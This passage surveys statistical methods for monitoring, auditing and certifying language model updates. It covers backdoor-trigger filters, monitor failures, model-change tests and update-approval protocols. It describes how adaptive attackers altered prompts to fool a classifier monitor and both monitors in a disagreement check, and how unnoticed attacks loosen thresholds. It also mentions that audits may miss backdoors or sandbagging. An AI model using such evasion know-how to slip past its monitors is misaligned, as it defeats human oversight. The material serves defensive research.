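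*SAFER* also assumes independent draws from a fixed mixture of clean and malicious inputs, and its guarantee holds only as both samples grow large. Hu and colleagues prove that *OSCS* keeps the rate within the target plus an excess that vanishes over time, under conditions they call mild. An estimate built from past traffic needs time to reflect a new attack, so the rate may exceed its long-run limit during a sudden campaign.

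In *SAFER*'s tests, a fifth of the inputs contained a hidden trigger that an attacker had planted in the model during training. The tests covered 48 combinations of dataset, trigger, detector score and model. The average malicious share of accepted inputs exceeded the 10% target in 13 of them, but never by more than 1.7 percentage points. With a rival method that limits only false rejections, that share was often about 20%, about the same as with no filter. The tests used BERT and RoBERTa, small models that classify text. The code for *OSCS*, on huzr1999's GitHub page, uses the same two models for its trigger tests. Hu and colleagues report that *OSCS* also controls the malicious share of accepted inputs when the attacks are jailbreaks.

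### Attackers who respond to the monitor

An attacker who can see which prompts fail will change them until one succeeds, and the separation that *SAFER* assumes becomes the attacker's target.

Monitors that watch only a classifier's scores are weakest against attacks designed to fool that classifier. In one of Leong's tests, an automated attack altered 22 harmful prompts until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores raised no valid alarm in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks looked like harmless traffic. The monitor on Llama Guard, which the attack did not target, raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. With so few prompts, these counts are only a rough indication.

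This difference suggests comparing the scores of two classifiers. In a larger test, 49 altered prompts got past DeBERTa. An alarm for unusual disagreement between DeBERTa and Llama Guard caught 37 of them, and one for disagreement between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation caught 46. But an attacker who knows about the second classifier can target both. In a test with two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, both first scored 13 prompts as unsafe, and such an attack got 6 of these past both models. Another attack, also designed to keep the two scores close together, failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of models but on only 3 of 10 with another.

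A monitor can also stop working without any attack on its scores. Leong found that some reasoning models used as monitors reached a short output limit before giving a score, and the software then recorded a default score. For half its responses to contain a valid score, OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on harmless prompts and 117 on altered harmful prompts. The harmful prompts also differed in length and content, so the cause is unclear. If an operator uses harmless prompts to choose the limit, the monitor could fail during an attack, so a missing score should count as a failed check.

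The bounds for adaptive conformal inference and rolling risk control hold even against attackers of this kind. However, the updates need the true loss after each round, which may be unknown because successful attacks often go unnoticed.

Suppose an operator uses rolling risk control with a 1% target but notices only one in five successful attacks and counts the rest as harmless answers. The rule keeps the noticed failure rate near 1%, while the true rate may be 5%. Each unnoticed attack also loosens the release threshold slightly. If the attacker learns which attacks go unnoticed and uses only those, the noticed failure rate can fall while the true rate rises.

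Random audits make successful attacks harder to hide, because the attacker can't predict which answers a reviewer will check. As with corrections to a judge, the audits must include answers that the classifier passed. If reviewers check a random 2% of answers, there is a 36% chance that they miss all of 50 successful attacks. The chance of reviewing at least one reaches 95% only after 149 successful attacks, and the reviewer still has to recognise the answer as harmful.

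## Testing whether a model's behaviour has changed

Random audits can show that a system is failing more often, but not whether the cause is a new kind of prompt or a change in the model. An operator who uses a model through a provider may not know that it has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. To isolate the effect of the model, an auditor can give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare the answers.

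In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) use the term "behavioural shift auditing" for testing whether a model's behaviour has changed. A developer could use it to check whether fine-tuning for one task has changed behaviour elsewhere, and a regulator could use it to check that a provider still serves the model that passed an evaluation. Their method is a sequential two-sample test, which compares two growing sets of scores. It uses only the models' outputs, so the auditor doesn't need the weights.

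### How the test compares two models

1. The auditor draws a prompt at random from a fixed collection, and both models answer it. If the provider is going to withdraw the old model, the auditor has to store its answers beforehand.
2. A behaviour function gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues use Perspective API, a classifier whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic.
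3. A small neural network φ turns each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than 1/2. The auditor multiplies a betting wealth, which starts at 1, by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. The auditor raises an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ.
5. Otherwise, the auditor retrains φ on all the scores so far, to make the logarithm of the wealth grow as fast as possible, and draws the next prompt.

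Suppose the score is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and φ has learned to output −0.34 for harmful and 0.34 for harmless. With no tolerance, a prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.68 if only the new model's answer is harmful and by 0.32 if only the old model's answer is. If the scores match, the wealth stays the same. With graded scores, φ can also learn to detect changes that leave the average score unchanged, such as more answers at both extremes.

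### The null hypothesis and the false-alarm guarantee

The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε. Richter and colleagues define this distance as the largest value of

E[φ(old score)] − E[φ(new score)]

that any network of the permitted kind can produce. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator in step 3 averages at most 1 + ε. Since e^ε is never less than 1 + ε, the whole factor averages at most 1, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to δ. A badly trained network makes the test slower but doesn't affect this limit.

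The tolerance reduces the wealth on every prompt. At ε = 0.01, 1,000 prompts with matching scores shrink it to about 1/22,000, so a long safe history delays an alarm here too.

### The condition for eventual detection

Richter and colleagues prove that the test is certain to raise an alarm eventually if the network learns well enough. After t batches of prompts, the expected logarithm of the factor in step 3 must stay at or above

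3c√(log t / t),

where c depends only on q. This bound shrinks towards zero, so in practice the wealth has to keep growing after paying the charge ε.

They also argue that a suitable network exists whenever the distance exceeds ε. This is true at ε = 0, because a small enough bet on a real difference always grows on average. With a positive tolerance, the claim may fail, because a small bet may earn less than the charge and a large one may lose too much when it goes wrong.

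Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 5%, and the two models fail on unrelated prompts. If q is close to 1/2, the distance is just under 0.04. The table shows the results when the auditor knows the best bet from the start and δ is 5%.

| Tolerance ε | Average growth in log wealth per prompt | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 202 to 236 prompts |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 617 to 721 prompts |
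| 0.02 | −0.005 | An alarm may never come |

At ε = 0.02, the null hypothesis is false once the new rate passes about 3%, but the wealth doesn't grow on average until the rate reaches about 6%. Between these rates, the change exceeds the tolerance, but the auditor can't rely on the test to raise an alarm.

### Toxicity after fine-tuning

Richter and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They weakened the safety training by fine-tuning each model on 50,000 unsafe answers, and saved ten versions during fine-tuning. They compared each version with the original on up to 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with ε = 0 and δ = 5%, and repeated each comparison 48 times. Even for the versions closest to the original Llama model, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs. The test needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes, typically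 hundreds.

To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 runs per model of up to 4,000 prompts each, the test raised one false alarm for Llama and none for the other two models. An ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every 25 prompts, raised four in the same 72 runs. They present this as evidence that repeated testing inflates the error rate, but a difference of three alarms could easily be chance. The inflation was much clearer in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), where a z-test repeated on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75% of streams without a change.

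In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on five groups of tasks that were not meant to affect toxicity, such as mathematics and turning data into text. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama's outputs under two sets of sampling settings. With up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected a change larger than this in all five models in each of 24 runs. The largest rise in toxicity came from a group that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it exceeded the rise in a version of Llama they had deliberately trained to refuse less.

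The test detected changes less often as the tolerance rose towards each model's estimated distance from the original. For one model, it still raised alarms in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances above that distance. This could be chance, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise three or more alarms in 24 runs with probability 11.6%. The estimated distance could also be too low, because in a separate case study the estimates kept rising until the network had trained on the whole dataset. An auditor who sets the tolerance ε from a small sample may therefore get alarms for changes they meant to allow.

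### When the change is an improvement

The translation study shows that an alarm does not necessarily mean a model has got worse. Richter and colleagues scored translations between English and French or Spanish with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Adding examples to the prompt raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average from 0.168 to 0.177. They used the distance between the two sets of scores, about 0.0072, as the tolerance. They then compared Llama without the examples to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that averaged 0.297. After 100 prompts, the test had detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs.

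The test responds to both falls and rises in scores, because φ can learn to bet in either direction. To find out whether an update is better or worse, the auditor has to compare the scores directly or use a one-sided test.

With larger models, the test missed a substantial improvement. Adding examples to the prompt raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's average score from 0.079 to 0.121, which led to a tolerance of 0.0604. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, 55% higher than Llama without the examples, but the test detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. At this tolerance, it would probably also miss a decline of the same size. If the score measures safety, the auditor should base the tolerance on the increase in risk they can accept, rather than on how much the model's scores vary with its prompt or settings.

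### What the absence of an alarm supports

Suppose the old model has a certificate for a harm rate of at most 1%, and the audit of its successor uses a tolerance of 0.02. If the null hypothesis is true, the new rate could still be about 3%, so the auditor can't transfer the old certificate unchanged. A short audit can also miss a real change. Even with no tolerance and the best possible bet, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes between 1,739 and 1,908 prompts on average.

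To carry a certificate forward, the auditor needs an upper bound on the increase in risk. Say the old certificate bounds risk at 1% and a second procedure bounds the increase at 0.5 percentage points, each with a 5% error probability. The new risk on the same distribution of prompts is then at most 1.5%, with an error probability of at most 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise reports how large a change could go undetected when a comparison finds none.

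Any such bound covers only the tested configuration. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, 75% of which was harmful, then tested whether it would choose options that expanded its own resources or influence. It gave the acceptable answer less often than a version trained only on correct advice. The gap was 1.2 percentage points with reasoning switched on, which was within the noise, and 30.4 points with reasoning switched off.

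The result also depends on which behaviour is tested. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear changes in two of seven kinds of behaviour, although the overall score didn't change. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear on ordinary prompts. There may be no reliable score for deception or deliberate underperformance.

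Two models can also have the same distribution of scores and fail on different prompts. Suppose the old model fails only on a group that makes up 1% of the prompts, and the new model fails only on a separate group of the same size. The test finds no difference, although the models disagree on 2% of prompts. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often two versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or passing a request to a human. A disagreement isn't necessarily a failure, but the operator should inspect the request.

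### Tests for any change at all

Other tests look for any change in a model, whether or not it affects safety. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a service 800 short requests at regular intervals and compares the distribution of answers with an earlier baseline. In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in sampling temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In live monitoring, one alarm coincided with a hardware change that the provider confirmed.

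Chauvin and colleagues reduce the cost by using prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. On these prompts, even a tiny change in the model can change the output at the lowest temperature setting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, which sends a single letter and tracks the probabilities of the first output token. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. It can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure, and it doesn't measure whether behaviour got worse. An operator could use it to decide when to run a behavioural audit, but only if the service returns token probabilities.

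### A changed model or changed inputs

As in the earlier jailbreak example, risk can rise even if the model does not change. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 0.5% of programming questions and 6% of medical questions, and is certified to have a risk of at most 1%. Medical questions then grow from 5% to 40% of traffic. The table gives the resulting risk for this model and for an update that halves the rate of harmful answers to medical questions.

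| Model | 5% medical questions | 40% medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78% | 2.70% |
| Updated | 0.63% | 1.50% |

If the operator keeps the original model, its risk rises to 2.70% and the certificate no longer holds. An audit would still find no change, apart from the permitted false alarms. Drawing the audit prompts from current traffic wouldn't help, because the old and new copies of the model would both fail on 2.70% of them. To detect the rise, the operator has to compare the losses on current traffic with the 1% limit.

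If the operator deploys the update, a long enough audit with no tolerance would detect a change, and that change is an improvement. The risk is still 1.50%, almost twice what it was before the traffic changed. The audit doesn't measure this increase because it compares the two rows within one column, while users move from the top left of the table to the bottom right.

Besides the model and the prompts, retrieval systems, tools and refusal policies can also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists all three among the sources of drift after deployment. An auditor has to keep them fixed to isolate the model, but should send the prompts through the complete system to test whether the whole service has changed.

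A new version of the judge, the model that scores the answers, can also look like a change in behaviour unless the auditor uses it to rescore the stored answers. In continuous monitoring, new answers have no stored counterpart, so Li checks the judge separately. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items, and a betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the labels. A change in the product can't affect these items, so an alarm indicates that the judge has changed.

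When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt also set off the product alarm, but the method still attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. It could do this because it waited up to 300 items after the product alarm for a judge alarm. If both alarms occur in that window, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so it could miss a product that got worse at the same time.

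## Approving a sequence of model updates

A developer who updates a model has to decide whether the new version may replace the old one. That decision can be wrong, and even a correct approval may accept a small loss. Drug regulators face the same problem with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug only with the latest approved one, every drug can pass while the drugs get steadily worse, which statisticians call bio-creep.

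In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in medical software. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, but it had just proposed letting manufacturers deploy later changes under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated several such protocols, running each simulation 50 times.

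### Two simple approval rules

In the simulations, a manufacturer repeatedly proposes new versions of a diagnostic classifier. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five percentage points and at least one rises. The Baseline rule tests for this relative to the first approved model, and the Reset rule does so relative to the current one. Both run every test at a 5% error level.

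One simulation lowered quality in small steps. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated between proposals, so two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. Over 200 rounds, the Reset rule led to about nine approvals, and both measures fell from 79% to about 72%. The Baseline rule led to about one approval and kept both at 78%.

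The Baseline rule did badly when proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. Once the current model was far better than the first, a proposal could be much worse than the current model and still pass. Both measures ended at 75%, compared with 80% under the Reset rule.

Feng and colleagues designed these two simulations to provoke errors. In two others, where the proposals improved on average, neither rule caused a lasting decline. The risk therefore depends on what developers propose. A developer with no bad intentions may still propose a worse model because it is cheaper, easier to interpret or overfitted to its training data.

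### Comparing an update with every earlier model

A stricter protocol, aACP-BAC, requires each proposal to be acceptable relative to every model approved so far. It tests the proposal against these models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the proposal's full error level, because an unacceptable proposal can be approved only if it passes the first test it should fail.

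The protocol also limits errors across proposals. In the simulations, the levels of all tests in a moving window of 15 rounds added up to at most 0.2, so the expected number of bad approvals in any window was at most 0.2. Over 150 rounds, this would still allow about two bad approvals on average.

In the two simulations where the simple rules failed, aACP-BAC led to no bad approvals, and both measures ended at 78% and 80%, but it approved good updates more slowly. When every proposal improved both measures by four points, they averaged 75.3% over the whole run under aACP-BAC, compared with 77% under the Reset rule. Feng and colleagues write that the final models under a related protocol, aACP-BABR, and the Reset rule differed by 4% in this simulation, but their table gives 80.2% for both.

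The guarantee assumes that the patient population does not change. In a fifth simulation, the proposed models were worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. With aACP-BAC, both measures ended at 63%, whereas keeping the first model would have left them at 77%. Distribution shift can therefore make a protocol that was reliable on stable data approve the wrong model.

### False approvals and permitted losses

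Each test in a series of updates adds another chance of a false approval, as with the monthly certificates described earlier. Losses can also build up even when every test gives the right answer, because ten updates that are each allowed to lose one point can together lose ten.

The Reset rule's decline in the first simulation was of this second kind, since each proposal was acceptable relative to the current model. A lower error level wouldn't have prevented the decline, but comparing each proposal with all earlier models did, because it keeps each measure within one margin of the best value any approved model has reached. A fixed limit also works. If every version must have a risk of at most 1%, correct approvals can't raise the risk above 1%, however many updates follow.

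### Dividing the error budget

To limit false approvals, the developer can set an error budget δ for the whole series and divide it among the tests. Statisticians call this alpha-spending because they usually write an error probability as α, but here α is the target risk and δ is the error probability. If the developer plans ten tests, each can get a tenth of the budget. With δ = 5% and a limit of 1%, each test needs 528 clean prompts instead of 299.

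An open-ended series needs shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use

δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)),

where k is 0 for the first test. The shares are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on. Each equals δ/(k + 1) − δ/(k + 2), so the intermediate terms cancel and the total never exceeds δ. With a 5% budget, the first test of a 1% limit needs 368 clean prompts, the tenth 766, the hundredth 1,216 and the thousandth 1,673. The cost rises slowly because the number of prompts depends on the logarithm of the share.

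Tangri and Calliess designed their method for control policies that learn in simulation before they take over a real system. When a test ends in approval, its share of the budget carries over to the next test, which then needs less data. The method still guarantees that there will probably be no false approval at all. Until the first false approval, every approved candidate was safe, and testing a safe candidate can't produce a false approval, so its share remains unused. If the first nine tests all ended in approval and their full shares carried over, the tenth test would have a share of 4.5% and need 308 clean prompts. The published method reserves part of each share for further attempts after a refusal, so it would need somewhat more prompts.

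Alpha-investing can also restore the budget, but usually with a weaker guarantee. Each test uses some of the budget, and the developer gains more after a success. In aACP-BABR, a success is a new benchmark, meaning an approved model that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The test levels in a window can total at most 0.2 × (1 + the number of new benchmarks), so three new benchmarks raise the limit from 0.2 to 0.8. The protocol limits bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks, so a developer who makes many real improvements is also allowed more bad approvals.

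If the developer can't earn the budget back, the levels eventually become too small to approve anything with a realistic amount of data. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Feng and colleagues avoid it in aACP-BAC by returning each test's level when the test leaves the window. They write that neither aACP-BAC nor aACP-BABR can control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. As a possible solution, they suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and an automatic protocol handles the updates in between.

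### Reusing one test set

These calculations assume new labelled data for every test. Developers often reuse one test set because labels are expensive, but they learn something about the data from each result. A developer who keeps changing a model until it passes may fit it to the peculiarities of that test set.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, let the developer learn only whether each update passed its test. The second update can then take two forms, depending on the first result, and the third can take four. A series of ten has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible updates. All of them follow from the developer's strategy and the pass-or-fail results, so the developer can treat them as hypotheses fixed in advance.

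A Bonferroni correction divides the error budget by 1,023. For a 1% limit and δ = 5%, a test set of 988 prompts would be enough to approve all ten updates if none of them failed on any prompt. Ten separate test sets would need 5,280 prompts in total. Each further update doubles the number of possibilities but adds only about 69 prompts to the test set. If the developer also learned how many prompts each update failed, there would be many more possibilities and the correction would have to be stricter.

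Feng and colleagues consider even this correction too strict, because it reserves most of the budget for updates the developer will never propose. Their methods give more of the budget to likely updates and, after an approval, pass it on to later ones. A developer who is certain that every update will pass can test each one at the full 5%, but the first refusal leaves no budget for any other update. Two of the methods also use the similarity between successive models, which tend to pass or fail together. In the experiments, the new methods controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

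No correction for reuse can make an old test set represent current traffic.

### DISCERN: labelling only disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the cost of new labels by comparing the old and new models' predictions. If both models make the same prediction on an input, they have the same loss, whatever the correct answer is. The change in average loss therefore comes entirely from inputs where they disagree. For losses between 0 and 1, this change can't exceed the disagreement rate ρ.

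Suppose an operator updates a guardrail that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and the two versions disagree on 60 of 10,000 prompts. The new version's error rate on this sample can be at most 0.6 percentage points higher than the old version's, because they differ only on those 60 prompts. The operator can establish this limit without knowing any of the correct labels.

The method, called DISCERN, has two stages.

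1. Both models run on current traffic, and a confidence sequence tracks their disagreement rate. If its upper end falls below the tolerance ε, the update passes without labels.
2. Otherwise, the operator labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A second confidence sequence tracks the change in loss. The update passes if the upper end is below ε, and an alarm sounds if the lower end is above 0.

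The two stages share the error probability, and the operator can check the results continuously. As in Xu and colleagues' method, a judge model can help choose what to label without invalidating the guarantee, provided that every disagreement has a minimum chance of selection and no decision to label depends on the correct answer.

Balachandran proves that the number of labels needed grows like ρ²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ρ is the rate at which the two models disagree. If the operator doesn't run both models on unlabelled traffic, the number grows like ρ/ε². At a disagreement rate of 5%, the formulas suggest that running both models reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 20, though they leave out constants.

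### Label costs and error rates

Most of the experiments used small classifiers trained on fixed features of texts, documents or images. Balachandran replayed 715 pairs of old and new classifiers as streams of data. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of harmless updates needed no labels. The 163 audits where the disagreement rate was above 1% used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same kind of confidence sequence used labels on all traffic.

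The number of labels grew almost perfectly linearly with the disagreement ρ, at roughly 200 labels per percentage point, rather than with ρ². Balachandran presents this as confirmation of the theory, but the experiment supports the saving without testing the quadratic rate, because a lower-order term in the bound dominated at this tolerance.

In streams with a fixed distribution, the 95% confidence sequence excluded the true change in loss in one of 4,290 streams. The method detected 651 of 660 updates that raised the loss by at least two points, and gave no false alarms in 2,406 streams. When the distribution changed in sudden bursts, the confidence sequence missed the moving average in 15.9% of streams. Restarting it every 2,000 inputs reduced the error to 6.5% of windows, slightly above the intended 5%.

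Balachandran also fine-tuned four Pythia language models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to classify film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. These tests covered 70 updates and 140 streams. The confidence sequence failed in about 2% of streams, there were no false alarms, and the method detected about 92% of the harmful updates. When an update only stored the added weights at lower precision, certification took a median of 4 labels at every model size according to one passage of the paper, but 24 for the smaller models according to another.

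The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers scored by a judge, because the proof requires the loss to depend only on the prediction and the correct label. Two chat models also seldom write exactly the same answer, so their disagreement rate would be close to 100% and the first stage would never pass an update. An operator could use DISCERN for an updated guardrail that returns one of a few fixed verdicts, but not directly for the chat model behind it.

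### Ten updates that all pass

Balachandran states that DISCERN rules out bio-creep over an unlimited series of updates. The proof divides an error budget among the audits, so that with high probability no audit gives a false verdict. But a pass means only that the loss rose by less than the tolerance, ε. If the tolerance is one point and ten updates each raise the loss by 0.9 points, every pass is correct, but the loss rises by nine points in total. The result therefore prevents an accumulation of false approvals, but not bio-creep in its original sense.

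In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) recognise that permitted losses add up across releases. They suggest that developers could compare every release with a fixed reference model or limit the cumulative loss, but they test neither option.

Both remedies would increase the number of prompts or labels that DISCERN needs. To keep ten updates within one point in total, the operator could allow each a tenth of a point. A simple test with a fixed sample size would then need 2,995 prompts without a disagreement, instead of 299, to pass an update without labels. In the labelling stage, Balachandran's upper bound would grow by a factor of between 10 and 100. Comparing each update with the original model keeps the tolerance at one point, but the updated models drift further from the original over time. If each of ten updates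 changes a different 0.5% of predictions, the tenth model disagrees with the original on 5% of traffic and can no longer pass without labels.

### Slices, envelopes and labelling designs

Operators can use three other 2026 designs to answer different questions about an update. The table compares these designs with DISCERN, assuming the operator sets a limit of one percentage point for each of ten updates.

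| Design | What one pass establishes | Labels needed | What ten correct passes can still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Average loss rose by less than 1 point | None, or some disagreements | A 10-point rise in loss |
| Slice-wise tests | No group's score fell by more than 1 point | All test examples | A 10-point fall in any group |
| Change envelopes | At most 1% of decisions outside a declared region changed | None | Changes to 10% of decisions outside the declared regions, and any change inside them |
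| SOLD | Accuracy rose by more than 1 point, or changed by at most 1 point | Selected prompts | A 10-point fall in accuracy |

**Slice-wise tests.** An update can raise the average score and still harm one language or group of users. Zhang and colleagues test every group separately, and the developer keeps the old model unless all groups pass. Each test can use the full error level, because a harmful update can be approved only if it passes the test for a group it harms. If the developer tries several candidates, the developer has to split the error budget among them.

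Each update must pass a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is within the tolerance. Some developers instead release an update unless a test shows that the loss exceeds the tolerance, so poor data makes a harmful update more likely to pass. Suppose a score has truly fallen by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. The developers' rule releases the update 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test does so less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 groups and 512 examples in each, one group's score fell slightly more than the tolerance allowed. The developers' rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the exact non-inferiority test did so in 2.6%.

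The tests need a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a tolerance of three points for each digit. The developer would have kept the old model in every run, even when further training raised average accuracy. With about 36 examples per digit, the margin for sampling error at the 5% level is 41 points. To pass, the new model's measured accuracy would have had to rise by about 38 points on every digit, which was impossible because the old model was already about 95% accurate. If measured accuracy stayed the same, the new model would need about 6,660 examples per digit to pass.

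**Change envelopes.** A useful update is supposed to change some decisions, so it may fail DISCERN's label-free stage even if it has no side effects. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) have the developer declare, before training, the region of inputs that the update should affect. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the region afterwards. Any changed decision outside the region counts as leakage, even if the new decision is better, so measuring leakage requires no labels. Testing 172 prompts from outside the region is enough to certify leakage of at most 2% with 95% confidence, provided none of their decisions change.

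Ordinary fine-tuning changed many decisions outside the intended subject. When Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on medical questions, 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects changed. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the side effects. Another update, meant to make the model classify science and technology news as business, changed 21.8% of its decisions outside news classification. Because the training examples always listed the options in the same order, the model had partly learned to prefer the letter for business. Shuffling the options reduced the share of changed decisions outside news classification to 7.9%.

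Leakage fell further when training also penalised departures from the old model's answers on unlabelled prompts. With this penalty, a few hundred to a few thousand prompts were enough to certify that several kinds of update had at most 5% leakage. No update qualified on open-ended chat, where processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of answers even when the model was unchanged.

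Usama and Qadir's guarantee accounts for small changes that accumulate, adding up the leakage of successive updates to bound the total change outside all the declared regions. If each update may leak 5%, the bound reaches 100% after twenty updates and no longer limits the change. Inside the declared regions, the operator still needs labels to find out whether an update did harm.

**Labelling designs.** *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. SOLD uses a judge to choose which prompts people should label. The judge also estimates which version answered each prompt in a pool correctly, and human labels correct the estimate. Unlike in DISCERN, the judge's predictions are part of the estimate itself. Betting tests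 allow labelling to stop once the evidence is sufficient, while keeping the probability of a wrong decision within a preset limit.

Neyman allocation, a common approach, can be a poor choice for a betting test. It minimises the variance of the estimate by choosing prompts in proportion to the judge's uncertainty. Suppose the judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. Neyman allocation rarely picks this prompt, so its label would get a large weight if it were picked, and the bettor has to keep every bet small in case the judge is wrong. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, such a prompt restricts the bets about eleven times as much as one where the judge is very uncertain.

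SOLD selects each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. In simulations and on two sets of language model data, it needed fewer labels in total than every other method tested. Under Neyman allocation, improving the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels needed, because a more confident judge leads to more prompts that are rarely selected.

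SOLD's guarantee covers one decision about a fixed pool of prompts. For a series of updates, the developer has to divide the error budget among the decisions. Drawing a new random sample each time would keep each decision valid for that pool, but after several rounds of tuning to the pool's labels, performance on it may no longer represent performance on other traffic.

### Regulatory duties after release

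According to Usama and Qadir, the FDA now lets medical device makers specify future modifications in a predetermined change control plan. In the 2019 proposal that Feng and colleagues studied, the manufacturer had to list the expected changes and the procedure for checking them. Once the FDA approved both, the manufacturer could deploy changes without another review if they followed the procedure, but the proposal didn't specify a statistical test. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that a system makes through learning don't require a new conformity assessment if the provider predetermined them in the original one. According to Balachandran, Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release in proportion to the risk, and Article 12 requires logs that make changes traceable. Balachandran suggests using DISCERN's audit records as evidence for both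 requirements, but doesn't claim that they would satisfy the law.
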